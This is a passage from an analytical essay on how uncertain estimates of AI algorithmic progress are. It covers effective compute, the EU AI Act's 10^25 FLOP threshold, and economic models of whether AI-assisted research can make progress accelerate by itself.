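The rest of the gap is ordinary uncertainty, which is large. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay by Anson Ho, the lead author of both studies, reviews the evidence and calls it "pretty shoddy". The original 95 percent range for his 2024 figure was equivalent to 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. A recalculation with newer data widened it to 1.5-fold to 64-fold. For the 2025 figure, the range across model families is 2-fold to 50-fold. Single comparisons can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that monthly rate continued for a year, progress would be 5¹²-fold, or more than 200 million-fold.

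Ho's best guess for all stages of training is 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. Compounded over five years, that range alone spans seven orders of magnitude.

Some estimates agree much better than this. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists halving times of 8 months, from Ho's 2024 result; 6 months, from a guess by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic; and 7½ months, from the falling prices of publicly available models. But a guess by someone who follows the research may not be independent of it, and prices reflect the cost of running a model, which can fall even if the cost of training one doesn't. Three estimates this uncertain would seldom agree so closely except by luck or because some influenced others.

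### Progress that depends on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that algorithmic progress depends on training compute, although effective compute treats the two as separate factors. They trained small models with old and new designs and compared how much compute each needed. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older type it replaced, and at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP it was 26 times as efficient. Extrapolating the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times.

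Most of that gain comes from two changes, the switch to Transformers and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text used to train it. If this is right, much of the apparent algorithmic progress comes from a few old inventions that help more as developers spend more on computing, rather than from a steady stream of new ones. A forecast that assumes slower growth in computing power but keeps algorithmic progress at its old rate would then be too optimistic.

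The weakness is that the result for 10²³ FLOP extrapolates at least five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, none of which used more than 10¹⁸ FLOP. The experiments also didn't test better training data, which Ho thinks explains a large part of recent progress.

### From effective compute to capability

GPT-5 probably used less training compute than OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.5, although OpenAI has published neither figure. GPT-5 scores 2.65 on the scale that combines 38 tests, and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. The best models were improving by about 0.55 a year, so the gap equals about a year of progress. Ho and colleagues also found that scores on this scale correlate with the length of the tasks that models can complete. By their formula, GPT-5 should be able to complete tasks about eight times as long as GPT-4.5 can.

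The main reason seems to be reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem before answering. With this training, o3-mini, which OpenAI advertised as a small model, scores 2.29, well above GPT-4.5. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models became about 10 times as efficient on science and mathematics tests. Reasoning models also do more computing each time someone uses them, which their training compute doesn't include. In an informal test, o1 and o3-mini wrote about 2.5 times as many tokens as GPT-4o.

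Researchers usually calculate algorithmic progress as whatever improvement training compute doesn't explain, so the estimate also includes the effects of better data, longer answers and practice on the tests. A defender of effective compute could argue that GPT-5 had better algorithms and therefore more effective compute. The defender may be right, but effective compute calculated this way can account for any result afterwards. That makes it a useful summary of past progress but a poor way to predict what the next model will do.

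Two models with the same score on the single scale can also have quite different abilities. Anthropic's models do better than their scores predict on a programming test and worse on a test that uses images, while some of Google's models do the reverse.

### The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold

The European Union's AI Act uses training compute to identify general-purpose models that pose "systemic risks". Epoch AI gives the threshold as 10²⁵ FLOP. A model that crosses it is presumed to pose such a risk, but the developer can argue that it doesn't. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold for other reasons.

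The rule therefore depends on compute separating models well enough to decide which ones deserve a closer look. Compute doesn't have to determine what a model can do, and nothing special has to happen at 10²⁵. The rule also depends on developers being able to count their own compute, which is a reasonable assumption because they have the records.

Outsiders have a harder time telling whether a model exceeds the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Suppose they estimate that a model was trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The chance that it exceeds the threshold is 94 percent if the estimate has a spread of 0.3, Epoch AI's best grade, but only 70 percent if the spread is 0.9, its worst grade.

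A fixed compute threshold also becomes a poorer guide to capability as methods improve. If algorithmic progress is 3-fold a year, developers can match a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP with less than 4 × 10²³ three years later. At 10-fold a year, they need only 10²². The law lets the Commission change the threshold, but to choose a new one it must estimate how fast algorithms improve, which is the less certain of the two factors in effective compute.

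### Can AI research sustain its own acceleration?

AI systems now help to write the software for their successors. If better models speed up research enough, progress could keep accelerating even with no more researchers or chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reduce the question to a product of three factors:

feedback = return to research × research uplift × capability response

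Above 1, progress speeds up by itself. Below 1, it slows down unless people keep adding researchers or computing power.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, both on a logarithmic scale. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency grows 3-fold a year, based on Ho's 2024 study. AI companies' staff and the world's stock of AI chips have both grown at about that rate, so they assume the same growth for effort, which gives a return of 1.

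Multiplying effective compute by e (about 2.7) adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the measure of capability used here. This gain is the capability response. The index is a rescaled version of the scale on which GPT-5 scored 2.65.

Research uplift is how much one more index point increases research effort. Cunningham and colleagues have "almost no evidence" for it, so they first calculate how large it would have to be, which is 1/6.5, or about 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

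Cunningham and colleagues then make a rough guess at the actual uplift. In early 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the best Claude model of early 2025, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. At that rate the feedback is 0.56, so they conclude that AI progress is probably not sustaining its own acceleration yet.

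This conclusion is fragile. The result is only a quarter of an order of magnitude below 1. If each of the three factors is uncertain by a factor of 2, and their errors are independent, there is about a one-in-three chance that the true value is above 1. Changing the rate of algorithmic progress is enough to reverse the answer:

| Algorithmic progress per year | Return to research | Uplift needed per point | Feedback if uplift is 9% |
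|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 9.4% | 0.92 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7.3% | 1.18 |
| 20-fold | 2.7 | 5.6% | 1.54 |

The third row uses Ho's own best guess, so a reader who prefers his newer number to his older one gets the opposite verdict.

But the table's 3-fold growth in research effort may be out of date too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. An OpenAI chart (described in Willison, 2026) shows the median researcher's spending on AI agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day by late August. If research effort now grows 10-fold a year as well, the return goes back to 1. The two growth rates have to come from the same period, and nobody outside the companies has both for 2026.

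The uplift is even less certain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR, where two of them work, surveyed technical workers and found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Faster researchers also don't speed up everything, because experiments still need chips. If labour makes up a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort by only about 1.6 times. That is 3 percent per point, which keeps the feedback below 1 in every row.

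However, 9 percent is an average over 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last eight points, the current uplift is about 19 percent, enough to cross the threshold even with 3-fold progress. Cunningham and colleagues think the uplift is rising, so we can't infer much about the next model from a past average.

They also describe a way to calculate uplift from spending, which multiplies the share of research spending that goes on running AI models by a number that expresses how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies of the same one. Older research puts that number at 0.15 to 0.3. At 0.3, companies would have to spend about half of their research budgets on running models to reach an uplift of 15 percent. At 0.15, even the whole budget would not quite be enough. With 10-fold algorithmic progress, a quarter to a half would be enough. The bound is useful,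 but the 0.15 to 0.3 range combines two studies of different tasks and earlier models.

### Opposing readings

Ho draws two opposite lessons from the research on algorithmic progress. Progress faster than 3-fold makes a self-sustaining acceleration more likely, as in the table. But if most of the gains came from using old inventions at larger scale, researchers would get less out of new ideas without more training compute, and AI researchers would face the same limit. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which better algorithms do nothing until training compute catches up. The capability response would then be zero for a while, and so would the whole product. Ho concluded that a self-sustaining acceleration is less likely than he had thought, but he doesn't rule it out.

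AI agents may also be doing only the easy part of research. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) note in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* that several researchers think agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. One test used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people had already made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. The Decoder reports in *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* that METR gave six AI models a highly optimized version and up to $10,000 each, and that their contributions were small. However, the contest tests one narrow kind of research, and the version the models started from had few easy improvements left.

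In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists behind the calculation call their choice of numbers "very loose and meant to be a first draft". They don't find the evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Waiting to see whether progress speeds up might not settle the question either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which models the same loop, finds that self-amplification can begin before progress visibly speeds up. Rapid progress can also happen without self-amplification. If companies share their improvements, the industry as a whole can pass the threshold while every company is still below it, so a calculation from one company's figures could miss this.

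Direct measurement of the uplift would help most. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish how much they spend on running models for research, and to run randomized trials measuring how much more productive researchers become with a more capable model. A company could give some teams the new model a few weeks before the others and compare their results.
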